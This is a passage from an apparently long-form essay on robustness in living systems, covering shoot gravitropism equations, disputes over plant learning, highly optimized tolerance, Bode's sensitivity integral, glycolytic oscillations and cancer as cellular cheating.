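A shoot whose base is clamped horizontally starts curving upwards along its whole length. The tip reaches the vertical first because the bending below it adds up. The parts nearer the base are still tilted, so they keep curving and carry the tip past the vertical. The tip then starts curving back, while the base goes on curving because the clamp keeps it horizontal.

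Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013), in *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, added a second term:

∂C/∂t = −βA − γC

The constant γ is the shoot's sensitivity to its own curvature, which botanists call proprioception. Any curved part tends to straighten, whichever way it points. Bastien, Moulia and colleagues (2012) solved both equations exactly in *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants*. The table uses these solutions to compare the tilt of the tip for a 10 cm shoot that can bend along its whole length, with β = 0.25 per centimetre per hour and γ = 0.5 per hour. These values are only for illustration. A minus sign means the tip has gone past the vertical.

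| Hours after clamping | Senses tilt only | Senses tilt and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1.5 | −36° | −14° |
| 5 | 27° | 2° |
| 10 | −22° | 1° |

When the shoot senses only tilt, the solution is A = A₀J₀(2√(βst)), where A₀ is the starting tilt, s is the distance from the base and J₀ is a Bessel function, a wave whose swings shrink slowly. The shoot becomes wavier over time. After ten hours its tilt passes through vertical at three points, and the curve at its base is still tightening.

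When the shoot senses both, it stops moving once the two terms cancel, which gives

A = A₀e^(−βs/γ)

The tilt is 90° at the clamp, 33° after 2 cm, 12° after 4 cm and 0.6° at the tip. Some tilt always remains, as in proportional control, because the urge to straighten balances the urge to turn upwards. (The approximation exaggerates how fast a horizontal shoot starts to bend, since the sine of 90° is 1 but the angle is 1.57 radians.)

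The shoot's behaviour depends on a single number, B = βL/γ, where L is the length that can bend. In the example, B is 5. If B were 1, the tip would never swing past the vertical but would come to rest at a tilt of 33°. A shoot with a higher B gets closer to upright but overshoots more on the way.

### How well the equation fits

Bastien, Bohr and colleagues compared the equation with shoots from 11 species of flowering plant. For nine of the species, they clamped plants horizontally in the dark. They used 30 wheat seedlings, 15 *Arabidopsis* plants and only five plants each of bean, sunflower, pea, tomato, chili, raspberry and carnation. For the other two, they used older measurements of *Impatiens* stems and poplar trunks. *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism* (Bastien, Douady and Moulia, 2014) describes the data in more detail.

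The equation reproduced the bending and straightening of all the organs, although the largest were about a hundred times the size of the smallest. Researchers can estimate B from simple measurements of a plant and use it to explain most of the plant's movement. This is good evidence that something in the shoot opposes curvature. More direct evidence comes from plants on a clinostat, a machine that keeps turning them so that gravity has no constant direction. They bent after a brief pulse of light and then straightened with no light or steady gravity to guide them.

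Nobody is sure how a shoot senses its curvature, though the internal skeleton of its cells probably plays a part. The equation also implies that every organ's target shape is straight. *By hook or by crook* points out that some compound leaves stay curved while they develop, so at least some organs must have a different target curvature. The equation does seem to fit roots. *A quantitative model for spatio-temporal dynamics of root gravitropism* concludes that roots also need curvature sensing, and compares a root to a damped oscillator.

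Light adds a third term, −ν(A − Aₚ), where Aₚ is the direction of the light and ν is the sensitivity to it. A straight shoot then comes to rest between the two directions it detects, vertical and that of the light, at an angle of AₚM/(1 + M) from vertical, where M = ν/β. If the light comes from 40° off vertical and M is 1, the shoot points 20° off vertical. If brighter light raises M to 3, the angle becomes 30°. Bastien, Douady and Moulia found that this formula agreed well with two sets of measurements on oat coleoptiles.

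### Where a shoot stops recovering

Growth powers the bending, but it also makes recovery harder. When a curved section lengthens without changing its curvature, its two ends point in increasingly different directions. In the 2014 model, a shoot can keep small bends from growing into large ones only if it corrects curvature faster than it lengthens. The measured plants corrected curvature so much faster than they lengthened that Bastien and colleagues could ignore this effect.

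The other limit is permanent. In most stems, only the part just below the tip lengthens. Once a piece of stem has stopped lengthening, this kind of growth can no longer bend or straighten it. A stem tipped over late in its growth may therefore keep a bend near the base even though its tip points straight up.

A trunk has stopped lengthening, but it still thickens, and it can bend by making a special kind of wood, called reaction wood, on one side. Conifers make it on the lower side of a leaning trunk, where it expands and pushes the trunk up. Most broadleaved trees make it on the upper side, where it shrinks and pulls the trunk up. Judging by the poplar data, the posture equation can describe this movement too. *A method for the quantification of phototropic and gravitropic sensitivities of plants* applied the equation to three hardwood species in an exploratory test that also looked for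 reaction wood in tilted beech seedlings.

A thick trunk rights itself much more slowly than a thin one. A new ring of wood of thickness d, on a trunk of radius r, exerts a turning force proportional to r²d, while the trunk's resistance to bending is proportional to r⁴, so the ring produces a curvature proportional to d/r². A ring 2 mm thick bends a trunk with a radius of 20 cm only a hundredth as much as it bends one with a radius of 2 cm, and the weight of a large leaning crown also pulls the trunk further down. A sapling that a storm has pushed over can often stand up again, but an old tree usually can't. But if enough of its roots stay in the soil, branches on its upper side may grow into new vertical trunks.

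A felled tree, Flint's example, recovers differently. Many broadleaved trees have dormant buds under the bark near the base. Auxin from the growing tips above helps keep these buds dormant, so felling the tree lets them grow. The new shoots live on starch and sugar stored in the stump and roots until their own leaves can feed them. For centuries people have cut hazel and willow to the ground every few years and harvested the regrowth.

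This recovery fails in several situations.

- Most pines and spruces have no usable buds at the base, so the stump dies.
- Old trees of many species lose the ability to sprout.
- Cutting the new shoots repeatedly, before they have refilled the stores in the roots, eventually kills the tree.
- In the American chestnut, a fungal disease kills the trunk but spares the roots. The roots send up new shoots, and the disease usually kills those before they mature. Many of these trees are alive a century after the disease arrived but have never returned to full size.

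A stump that recovers often grows several trunks where there was one. Whether it has returned to the target set depends on whether the observer defined that set as full-grown trees or as trees with a single trunk.

### Trewavas and his critics

The British plant biologist Anthony Trewavas argued in 2003 that plants are intelligent. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, explains that Trewavas considers an organism intelligent, with or without a brain, if it solves problems of survival by perceiving its surroundings, combining the information and changing its behaviour. Roots are one of the main examples because they grow towards water and nutrients and away from poor soil.

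Richard Firn, another British plant biologist, replied that a plant is much less of an individual than an animal. He argued that its roots, leaves and shoots respond largely to their own local conditions, so it is misleading to credit the whole plant with a decision. The posture equation partly supports his view, since each piece of stem responds only to its own tilt and curvature. But the pieces aren't independent, because bending in one changes the tilt of all those above it, and in a coleoptile a signal from the tip controls the bending below.

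František Baluška and Stefano Mancuso went further than Trewavas. They promoted a field they called plant neurobiology and wrote of "plant synapses" and a "root-brain". The idea of a root-brain goes back to the Darwins, who compared the root tip to the brain of a lower animal. In 2007 Amedeo Alpi and 35 other scientists objected in a letter that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain, and that the new vocabulary confuses people without helping them understand plants. Most of them would still have agreed that plants send electrical signals and respond flexibly to their surroundings.

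Rosciglione, a philosopher, sensibly argues that scientists should describe plants in terms borrowed from neuroscience only if doing so leads to predictions beyond those that hormones and electrical signals already provide. DiFrisco and Gawne made a similar objection to explaining development by agency.

### Leaves that stop folding

Monica Gagliano tried to settle part of the dispute by testing whether plants learn. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (Gagliano, Renton et al., 2014), she and her colleagues used *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed. They dropped potted plants 15 cm onto foam 60 times in a row, and repeated this seven times in one day. The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of the day they had stopped closing. The researchers called this habituation, a simple form of learning in which an animal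 comes to ignore a harmless stimulus.

The plants might have stopped responding only because they were exhausted. To check, the researchers shook them for five seconds, and the leaves folded fully. Ten minutes later the plants still did not respond to the drop. Plants in dim light, which lose more by closing their leaves, stopped responding sooner and still did not respond to drops six days later. Some plants still did not respond after 28 days.

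The animal behaviour researcher Robert Biegler argued in 2017 that this wasn't sufficient evidence of habituation, partly because fatigue could explain some of it. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017) that exhausted leaves could not have folded when shaken. That rules out complete exhaustion, but a plant might respond to shaking because it is a stronger stimulus, or because the cells that detect drops had stopped working while others had not. The usual test for habituation in animals is whether an unfamiliar stimulus brings back the response to the familiar one, and shaking did not bring back the response to drops.

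The long-lasting effect is more interesting, because fatigue should pass within days. The researchers measured the leaves only at the end of each series of 60 drops, so they admitted that the plants might have forgotten the drops and quickly got used to them again. But getting used to them faster than plants that had never been dropped would still be a trace of past experience.

### Peas in a maze

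Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) made a much stronger claim in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew pea seedlings in the dark, each at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube with a small fan and a blue light at the top. Three times a day for three days, the fan started an hour before the light came on. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for others. The arm with the light varied between sessions, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear.

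On the fourth day the seedlings reached the fork. The 19 control seedlings had neither fan nor light, and all of them grew into the arm where the light had last been. The other 26 had only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the other arm. Of the seedlings trained with the fan and light in the same arm, 62% grew towards the fan. Of those trained with them in opposite arms, 69% grew away from it.

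Those percentages mean that 17 of the 26 seedlings grew into the arm where the fan signalled light. If each seedling had grown into an arm at random, 17 or more would have matched the fan's signal about 8% of the time. The result is striking mainly because all the controls grew towards the last light instead. The seedlings might have learned from the fan where light would appear, or the fan might only have disrupted their growth towards the last light and left them to grow at random. An earlier trial had shown that the fan alone neither attracted nor repelled them, but it had not tested for this disruption.

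Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants, an independent observer who did not know which treatment each plant had received, and controls for disruption by the fan. He found no significant difference between trained seedlings with the fan and those without it, whether fan and light had been together (61 seedlings against 60) or apart (42 against 40). But his control seedlings grew only slightly more often towards the last light, so there was little phototropism for the fan to override or disrupt. He had to exclude about 40% of his plants because they grew too fast or too slowly, and he used a different variety of pea.

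Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, answered that an experiment like Pavlov's needs a stimulus that always produces a response, as food makes a dog salivate. Light had not done this in Markel's experiment, so the experiment could not have shown learning. They suspected that light had leaked between his closely spaced tubes. In his *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel conceded that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect. He argued that leaks were too faint to matter, and that the perfect response in the original experiment was the surprising result. *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour of light, and the light in the tubes came mostly from above.

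Gagliano and her colleagues are right that Markel's experiment can't show that peas don't learn. However, the original result depends on the controls' perfect response, which Markel could not reproduce with nearly the same equipment. The missing response is a problem for both experiments, but a bigger one for the claim that peas learn. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier plant conditioning experiments, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, nevertheless counts the pea experiment as evidence that plants can learn by association. Rosciglione's review of September 2026 rates the pea evidence as insufficient and the *Mimosa* result as a possible case of minimal learning, if experimenters can exclude simpler explanations.

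### What would count as intelligence

Shoot posture is a good test of definitions of intelligence because hardly anyone disputes the facts. A shoot returns to nearly upright from many starting angles, combines signals from light and gravity, and corrects its own bends. By Trewavas's definition, this seems to count as intelligence. But *E. coli* also senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to survive, so it would qualify too. Some defenders of plant intelligence accept this, but then calling an organism intelligent means little more than that it is alive and well adapted.

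Others require learning. A shoot doesn't meet that requirement, because the sensitivities in the equation are constant and a shoot follows the same rule even after righting itself ten times. Rosciglione similarly requires that a cognitive organism combine several signals according to context, choose flexibly between responses and use information from beyond the present stimulus, in ways that simple stimulus and response can't explain. She reserves "intelligence" for flexible problem solving when more than one response is available. By these criteria, vernalization, in which a plant flowers only after a cold spell, is a kind of memory but not cognition. Roots searching for nutrients might qualify if experiments showed that they really choose between responses.

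Defining intelligence as requiring a nervous system excludes plants automatically. The requirement concerns what an organism is made of rather than what it can do. It is a reasonable rule for the word "neurobiology", the main concern of Alpi's letter, but a weaker one for "intelligence".

The last possible requirement is a representation, an internal state that stands for something the organism isn't currently detecting. As the theorem of Virgo and colleagues shows, an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs, so the requirement is useful only if it demands more than that. The pea experiment tested for this stronger kind of representation. Giving a seedling the fan without the light is like giving a rat the cue without the alcohol. If seedlings reliably grew towards light that only the fan predicted, the posture equation could not explain it, because the fan's effect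 would depend on what had happened on earlier days. Nobody has yet reliably repeated the pea result.

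## Robustness to some disturbances at the cost of fragility to others

An American chestnut recovers from felling but not from blight. Storms and fires have broken its trunks for millions of years, but the blight fungus arrived from Asia only around 1900. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that this pattern is common. They argued that when selection or an engineer tunes a system to the disturbances it usually meets, it handles those well but can fail badly when it meets rare or new ones. They called this highly optimized tolerance (HOT).

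### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding one tree. A single spark lands on the grid, and it is much more likely to land near one corner than elsewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of all sites that still hold a tree afterwards.

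If someone plants the trees at random, the yield rises with density only until about 59% of the sites are full. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly everything. Carlson and Doyle instead started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always at the site that raised the expected yield most. This produced compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks of empty sites, and yields above 0.9. The firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were likely, and large blocks grew where sparks were rare.

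The sizes of the fires follow a power law, so the chance of a fire larger than a given size falls only as a power of that size. Very large fires are therefore rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

The tuned forest is fragile in two ways that a randomly planted one isn't. A single misplaced tree in a firebreak lets fire cross into the next block. If sparks start to fall evenly over the grid, larger fires become more common than smaller ones, because a spark is more likely to land in a large block. Carlson and Doyle say that the model is not a realistic account of forests, and that a designer can protect against such errors by accepting a yield below the maximum.

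### Two threats and one budget

A smaller example makes the trade-off easier to calculate. Suppose a system faces one of two threats, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. It has a budget of 1 to divide between defences against them, and if a threat strikes, the loss is one divided by the share spent on it. The expected loss is

0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂, where r₁ + r₂ = 1

The expected loss is lowest when each defence's share of the budget is proportional to the square root of its threat's probability. At that point, moving a little of the budget from one defence to the other barely changes the expected loss. The best shares here are 0.909 and 0.091, which give an expected loss of 1.2. An even split gives a loss of 2.0 whichever threat strikes.

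If the probabilities swap, the tuned system's expected loss rises to about 10.9, while the even split's stays at 2.0. The tuned system already does worse than the even split once the rare threat's probability exceeds 9.1%.

Selection can still favour the tuned division. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolvability, states that, in general, a new part that protects against some conditions but exposes the organism to others is worth having if the protected conditions matter more, given how often they occur and how much harm they do. A lineage that has met the second threat only once in a hundred generations would do well with the tuned defence until conditions change.

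### What the forest does not show

Some of the early interest in HOT came from its power laws, which also appear in the sizes of earthquakes, power cuts and much else. But a power law is poor evidence that a system has been tuned. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes HOT as one of several mechanisms that produce power laws, and *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to get theirs. A power law can be derived from weaker assumptions. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) assumed a fixed cost per metre of firebreak and derived an exact power law from sparks that follow a bell curve. In their solution, where sparks are eight times as likely, the best blocks of forest have a quarter of the area.

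The power law for fire sizes in the highly optimized tolerance (HOT) forest model does not match records of real forest fires. In the model, fires more than ten times a given size are about 32 times rarer than fires above that size, but in the records they are only about three times rarer. Carlson and Doyle, who introduced HOT, called the power law its least important feature.

A second problem is that, according to *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, firebreaks take up almost none of the land on a large enough grid. On a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 sites, firebreaks every hundred sites take up 2% of the land, and no fire can burn more than 0.01% of it. That forest has a yield near 0.98 wherever the sparks fall, so it needs no tuning. On the 32 by 32 grid, three rows and three columns of firebreak take up 18% of the land, and the yield is about 0.78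 if sparks fall evenly. The trade-off therefore depends on protection being scarce. That is plausible for organisms, which need food for every defence, but it is an assumption of the model.

Newman and colleagues raised the most useful objection, that a designer needn't maximize average yield. The forester in their model is averse to large losses, so one huge fire counts for more than several small ones that burn the same number of trees. The resulting forest has smaller blocks where sparks are rare, and very large fires almost disappear. On a 128 by 128 grid, average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with strong.

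The two-threat example behaves similarly. Minimizing the average squared loss gives shares of 0.822 and 0.178. The expected loss rises from 1.20 to 1.26, but the loss when the rare threat strikes falls from 10.9 to 5.6. If the probabilities swap, the expected loss is also about 5.6, half as bad as before but still nearly three times the loss from an even split. Newman and colleagues conjectured that risk-averse designs would also cope better with errors and changed sparks, but did not test this.

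They left open which kind of design evolution produces. Selection might maximize average yield, but lineages that avoid disasters may last longer, since extinction is permanent.

### Bode's integral

HOT describes what tuning tends to do, and a better design can often soften the trade-off. Feedback is subject to a stricter limit, which the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in the 1940s. It concerns disturbances that repeat, such as gusts of wind, each with a frequency ω. The sensitivity S(ω) is the effect of such a disturbance with feedback, divided by its effect without. If |S| is 0.1, feedback reduces the effect to a tenth, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. In symbols, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain, the factor by which a signal changes in one trip around the feedback loop. Bode's result is that

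∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Where feedback suppresses disturbances, ln|S| is negative, so it must be positive at other frequencies. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. Reducing disturbances to a tenth of their size over one band of frequencies requires amplifying them tenfold over an equally wide band, or by 26% over a band ten times as wide.

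Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, states the equation for a single linear loop in which L and S are both stable and L falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If the system would run away without control, as a stick balanced on a fingertip would, *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) gives the right-hand side as π times the sum of the rates at which it runs away. This is positive, so total amplification exceeds total suppression.

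The toy body from the section on homeostasis shows how this happens. Suppose its temperature error fades at a rate of 1 on its own, and its heating follows the error with a lag of one time unit.

| Gain | Effect of a constant wind, compared with no feedback | Most amplified gusts repeat every | Effect of those gusts, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.8 time units | 1.8 |
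| 99 | 0.01 | 0.6 time units | 5.1 |

A constant wind is still blowing when the heat arrives, so the heat helps. But if cold gusts alternate quickly with warm spells, the heat that a gust triggers arrives during the warm spell and makes the body hotter. If the gusts come even faster, each one ends before the heating can respond much, so feedback makes almost no difference. A higher gain makes the body steadier in a constant wind, but it also strengthens the badly timed heat.

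Without the lag, the limit does not apply to the toy body, because its loop gain falls only as 1/ω. Proportional control then reduces disturbances at every frequency. Chen points out that the gain of practical mechanical systems usually falls at least that fast and often faster. Every real body also has some lag, because it cannot make heat instantly.

The integral also covers only feedback, so an animal that anticipates the wind can do better than it allows.

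### Oscillations in the breakdown of sugar

Cells break down glucose through a series of reactions called glycolysis, which produces ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Glycolysis uses two molecules of ATP for each glucose molecule before producing four. In yeast, the concentrations of the chemicals involved sometimes rise and fall regularly. Biologists have studied these oscillations since the 1960s, and many thought they were an accident of evolution.

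Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, argue that oscillations in glycolysis are a side effect of keeping ATP steady. Their model follows two quantities, ATP and a pool of intermediate chemicals. When ATP falls, the enzyme PFK speeds up the first stage, which spends ATP. A second stage then produces ATP. Let h be the strength of the feedback on PFK and k the speed of the second stage. In the simplest version, a lasting rise in demand lowers ATP by 1/(h − 1) times the rise, so stronger feedback makes the drop smaller. But ATP settles at a constant level only if h is between 1 and 1 + k, and feedback stronger than that makes it oscillate.

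With k = 3, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by 10% if h = 2 and by 5% if h = 3. Raising h to 4 would reduce the drop to 3.3%, but the cell would then begin to oscillate. It could prevent this by making more enzyme to speed up the second stage, or by using a more complicated enzyme there that ATP also slows. Real cells have this second feedback, and in the model it keeps ATP steady at h = 4.

Correcting an ATP shortage is difficult because speeding up the first stage uses ATP before the second stage produces any, which at first makes the shortage worse. Chandra and colleagues prove a stricter version of Bode's integral for this case. It gives most weight to frequencies below roughly k divided by the amount of ATP used in the first stage, so the cell can't spread the amplification thinly over very high frequencies. The limit holds for any linear feedback from ATP to the first enzyme, however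 complicated.

To test the model, the researchers tried to create the worst conditions for yeast. They grew cells on ethanol, starved them briefly and moved them suddenly to glucose without oxygen. Cells grown on ethanol contain less of the enzymes for the later reactions, which corresponds to a low k. The researchers tracked NADH, another product of glycolysis, in single cells by its natural fluorescence. In some cells, NADH fluctuated with a period close to the 36 seconds others had measured in dense suspensions of yeast, then settled at a higher level. It did not fluctuate in cells grown on glucose.

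This result matches the model's prediction, but the test is weak. Cells grown on ethanol differ from those grown on glucose in many ways besides k, and no single cell kept oscillating under any treatment. Sustained oscillations had appeared only in dense suspensions and in extracts from broken cells. Chandra and colleagues say their model is too simple to make precise predictions. The mathematical evidence that a trade-off exists is stronger than the experimental evidence that it explains the oscillations.

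Oscillations may also be useful in some cells. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites work suggesting that they help keep ATP high, and says their source is still debated. *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets* presents a model of insulin-releasing cells, in which oscillations in glycolysis set off bursts of electrical activity. Even if oscillations began as a side effect, natural selection could later have favored them in these cells.

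### Immune defence and other cases

An immune system has to attack infections without attacking the body, and these two aims conflict. TNF, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, helps to contain infections but also drives the inflammation of rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. Drugs that block TNF relieve the arthritis, but in 2001 Joseph Keane and colleagues reported 70 cases of tuberculosis in patients taking one of these drugs, infliximab. Many fell ill within weeks of starting it, which suggests that they had carried the bacterium for years while their immune systems held it in check. Doctors now test patients for tuberculosis before prescribing such drugs.

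Inherited differences show a similar conflict. People with an immune gene variant called HLA-B27 usually stay healthy for longer after infection with HIV, but they are much more likely to develop ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The variant is good evidence for a trade-off, but not that natural selection has balanced the two risks, because HIV is too recent to explain why the variant is common and most carriers never get the spinal disease.

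This trade-off is less strict than Bode's. A more sensitive alarm catches more infections but gives more false alarms, while a better alarm can reduce both missed infections and false alarms. Immune cells called T cells normally attack only if other cells give them a second signal, which those cells mostly produce when they detect signs of infection.

Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for the HOT pattern in three mathematical models of cell division. They varied the models' constants at random and measured which ones mattered most. The most fragile mechanisms included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This overlap is useful for finding drugs but is weaker evidence for HOT, because almost any complicated model is more sensitive to some constants than others, whether or not selection has tuned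 it.

*Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* describes a fragility that comes from passing many signals through a small, densely connected core of genes. If one route through the core fails, others remain, but a large enough disturbance to the core can disrupt the whole network, and another process can hijack the core. The chaperone Hsp90 is a similar weak point, since overloading it exposes many hidden genetic differences at once.

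### Why robustness needs a stated range

In the two-threat example, the tuned system is more robust than the even split if the first threat is common, but less robust if the second is. In a constant wind, the toy body with a gain of 99 is ten times as steady as the one with a gain of 9, but it is less steady in gusts that repeat every 0.6 time units. Ranking either pair by robustness requires specifying which disturbances count and how often each occurs.

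Flint's measure of robustness, which counts the kinds and sizes of disturbance a system absorbs, has the same gap. Unless the observer weights the disturbances, one the system meets every day counts as much as one it has never met.

Experiments on yeast show that robustness depends on the range of conditions tested. When geneticists deleted yeast genes one at a time, about four out of five deletions left cells that could still grow in a rich broth, which makes yeast look very robust to losing a gene. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions, including many drugs, and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them. Both results are valid measures of yeast's robustness, each for its own range of conditions.

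Some recent theory defines robustness relative to a specified range of disturbances. Blumenthal and Reddy (2026), in *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems*, model a population of cells that must return to a particular mix of cell types after a disturbance. They specify how likely each disturbance is, then calculate which signals the cells should exchange. If the cells can use only a few signals, the best ones carry information about the disturbances that are frequent or that take longest to fade on their own. Like the firebreaks, the signals are designed for the expected disturbances, so a different list of disturbances would give a different design.

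We can call one system more robust than another without specifying a range of disturbances if it does at least as well against all of them. Shargel, Sayama and colleagues (2003), in *Optimization of robustness and connectivity in complex networks*, found something close to this. Networks in which a few points have most of the connections survive random failures well but break up when those points are attacked. A network with an intermediate pattern of connections resisted random failures better than both those networks and more evenly connected ones, and it resisted attack nearly as well as the evenly connected ones. So a system can be far enough from its limits to improve in several ways at once. But such comparisons cover only the disturbances that someone thought to test, which for chestnuts would not have included blight before about 1900.

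## Cancer as conflict between cell and body

Cancer starts when some of the body's own cells keep multiplying after the tissue has enough of them. A healthy adult replaces huge numbers of cells every day but stays about the same size, because nearly every cell divides, rests or dies according to what the surrounding tissue needs.

Bacteria in a pond don't limit their division in this way, because a bacterium that stops dividing will soon have fewer descendants than its neighbours. Natural selection favours restraint in an animal's cells because they all descend from one fertilized egg and carry almost the same genes. A skin cell cannot leave descendants in the next generation, but the animal's eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes into that generation if the animal lives to breed. For this reason many biologists call a multicellular body a cooperative arrangement.

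Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, divide this cooperation into five parts and describe cancer as cheating on them. They use "cheating" to mean breaking a shared rule in a way that gives the cell an advantage, without implying that the cell has a strategy.

| What cooperating cells do | What cancer cells do |
|---|---|
| Divide only when the tissue needs new cells | Keep dividing |
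| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| Specialize in one job | Lose their specialization and form disordered masses |
| Share oxygen and nutrients | Attract blood vessels and use up more than their share |
| Maintain the protein mesh between cells | Break down the mesh and invade |

Aktipis and her colleagues looked for tumours and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and seaweeds, and found disordered, unspecialized masses in every form of multicellularity. The standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" leaves out this loss of specialization. Many of the older reports of such growths are hard to interpret, and pathologists still dispute some.

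### Selection among the cells of one body

Natural selection needs only things that multiply, differ and pass on their differences, and cells do all three. The lining of the oesophagus renews itself from a bottom layer of dividing cells called progenitors. Each division produces two new progenitors, two cells that specialize and move up to be shed, or one of each. In normal tissue, a division produces one progenitor on average, so the number of progenitors stays constant.

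If a mutation raises that average from 1 to 1.02 and the cells divide once a week, the average mutant clone (all the descendants of one mutant cell) grows 2.8-fold in a year, 170-fold in five years and 30,000-fold in ten, although its cells divide no faster than their neighbours. In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell proposed that tumours develop by repeated rounds of this process, with new mutations arising in clones that have already grown.

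In *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) found the same mechanism in mice. They deleted one or both copies of *Notch1* in scattered progenitors and tracked the clones. More of the mutant cells' daughters remained progenitors, although the mutant cells did not divide faster. When a clone lacked both copies, the normal cells at its edge also specialized and left the bottom layer sooner, which made room for the mutant cells.

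### Mutant cells in healthy tissue

Winning this competition is not enough to make a tumour, or most older people would have many. Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, took 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73 who had surgery for drooping lids, and sequenced 74 genes that contribute to cancer. Between 18% and 32% of the cells carried at least one driver mutation, which helps a clone to spread, yet the skin was working normally.

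To identify drivers, the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with silent ones, which selection should not affect. Six genes had far more protein-changing mutations than expected from the number of silent ones. Normal cells had an average of 0.27 driver mutations each, compared with 2.7 in squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. But a few clones had two or three driver mutations and were not malignant.

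The clones were also surprisingly small. Those with probably neutral mutations averaged 0.15 square millimetres, and those with mutations in *TP53*, a major tumour-suppressing gene, averaged 0.33. A clone growing exponentially for decades would be far larger, so something must slow its growth, most likely the surrounding cells.

Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a computer model of skin for *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, and in it many mutations are widespread only because they arose early in life. This is a good reason to distrust clone size as a sign of selection, but early timing doesn't explain the excess of protein-changing mutations.

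Mutant cells take over even more of the oesophagus. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) studied nine donors and found *NOTCH1* mutations in 12 to 80% of the oesophageal cells of those who were middle-aged or elderly. These mutations were several times rarer in oesophageal cancers. Abby and colleagues found a possible reason. When they deleted the gene in mice with tumours, the tumours grew more slowly. So a mutation can help a cell displace its neighbours and still make cancer less likely. In human samples, areas with and without working NOTCH1 were equally thick and dense.

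### Tumour cells that became a mouse

Some cells from malignant tumours can also go back to cooperating with the body. In 1975 Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee injected cells from a mouse teratocarcinoma into blastocysts, which are mouse embryos a few days old. Teratocarcinomas are cancers that contain a mixture of tissues and often small structures resembling early embryos, and researchers had maintained this one for eight years by transplanting it from mouse to mouse. Some of the injected embryos grew into healthy mice with tumour-derived cells in many tissues. These cells made the normal proteins for each tissue, and in one male they produced working sperm.

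Illmensee later faced allegations of fraud, but *Tinkering with genes and embryos* links them to his 1981 claim to have cloned mice. The teratocarcinoma result also has independent support. According to *Cellular reprogramming to model and study epigenetic alterations in cancer*, Ralph Brinster had already injected teratocarcinoma cells into blastocysts. The resulting mice kept skin grafts from the tumour's strain longer than usual, and one had patches of that strain's fur.

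Teratocarcinomas are a special case, though. *The origins of human pluripotent stem cells* explains that they come from germ cells (the precursors of eggs and sperm) or from embryos transplanted to the wrong place. Their cells are therefore close to embryonic cells, and Mintz chose ones with a normal number of chromosomes. Even so, in other experiments of the same period, some mice developed tumours from the injected cells. The embryo can bring some malignant cells back into normal development, but others lie outside its basin of attraction.

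### Why whales are not full of tumours

A larger body has more cells that could become cancerous. A human has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch 2025) presents a simplified model in which cancer risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan, because most cancers need five or six mutations. The model predicts that the human risk is 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times the mouse's. The actual difference is nowhere near that large, a discrepancy known as Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

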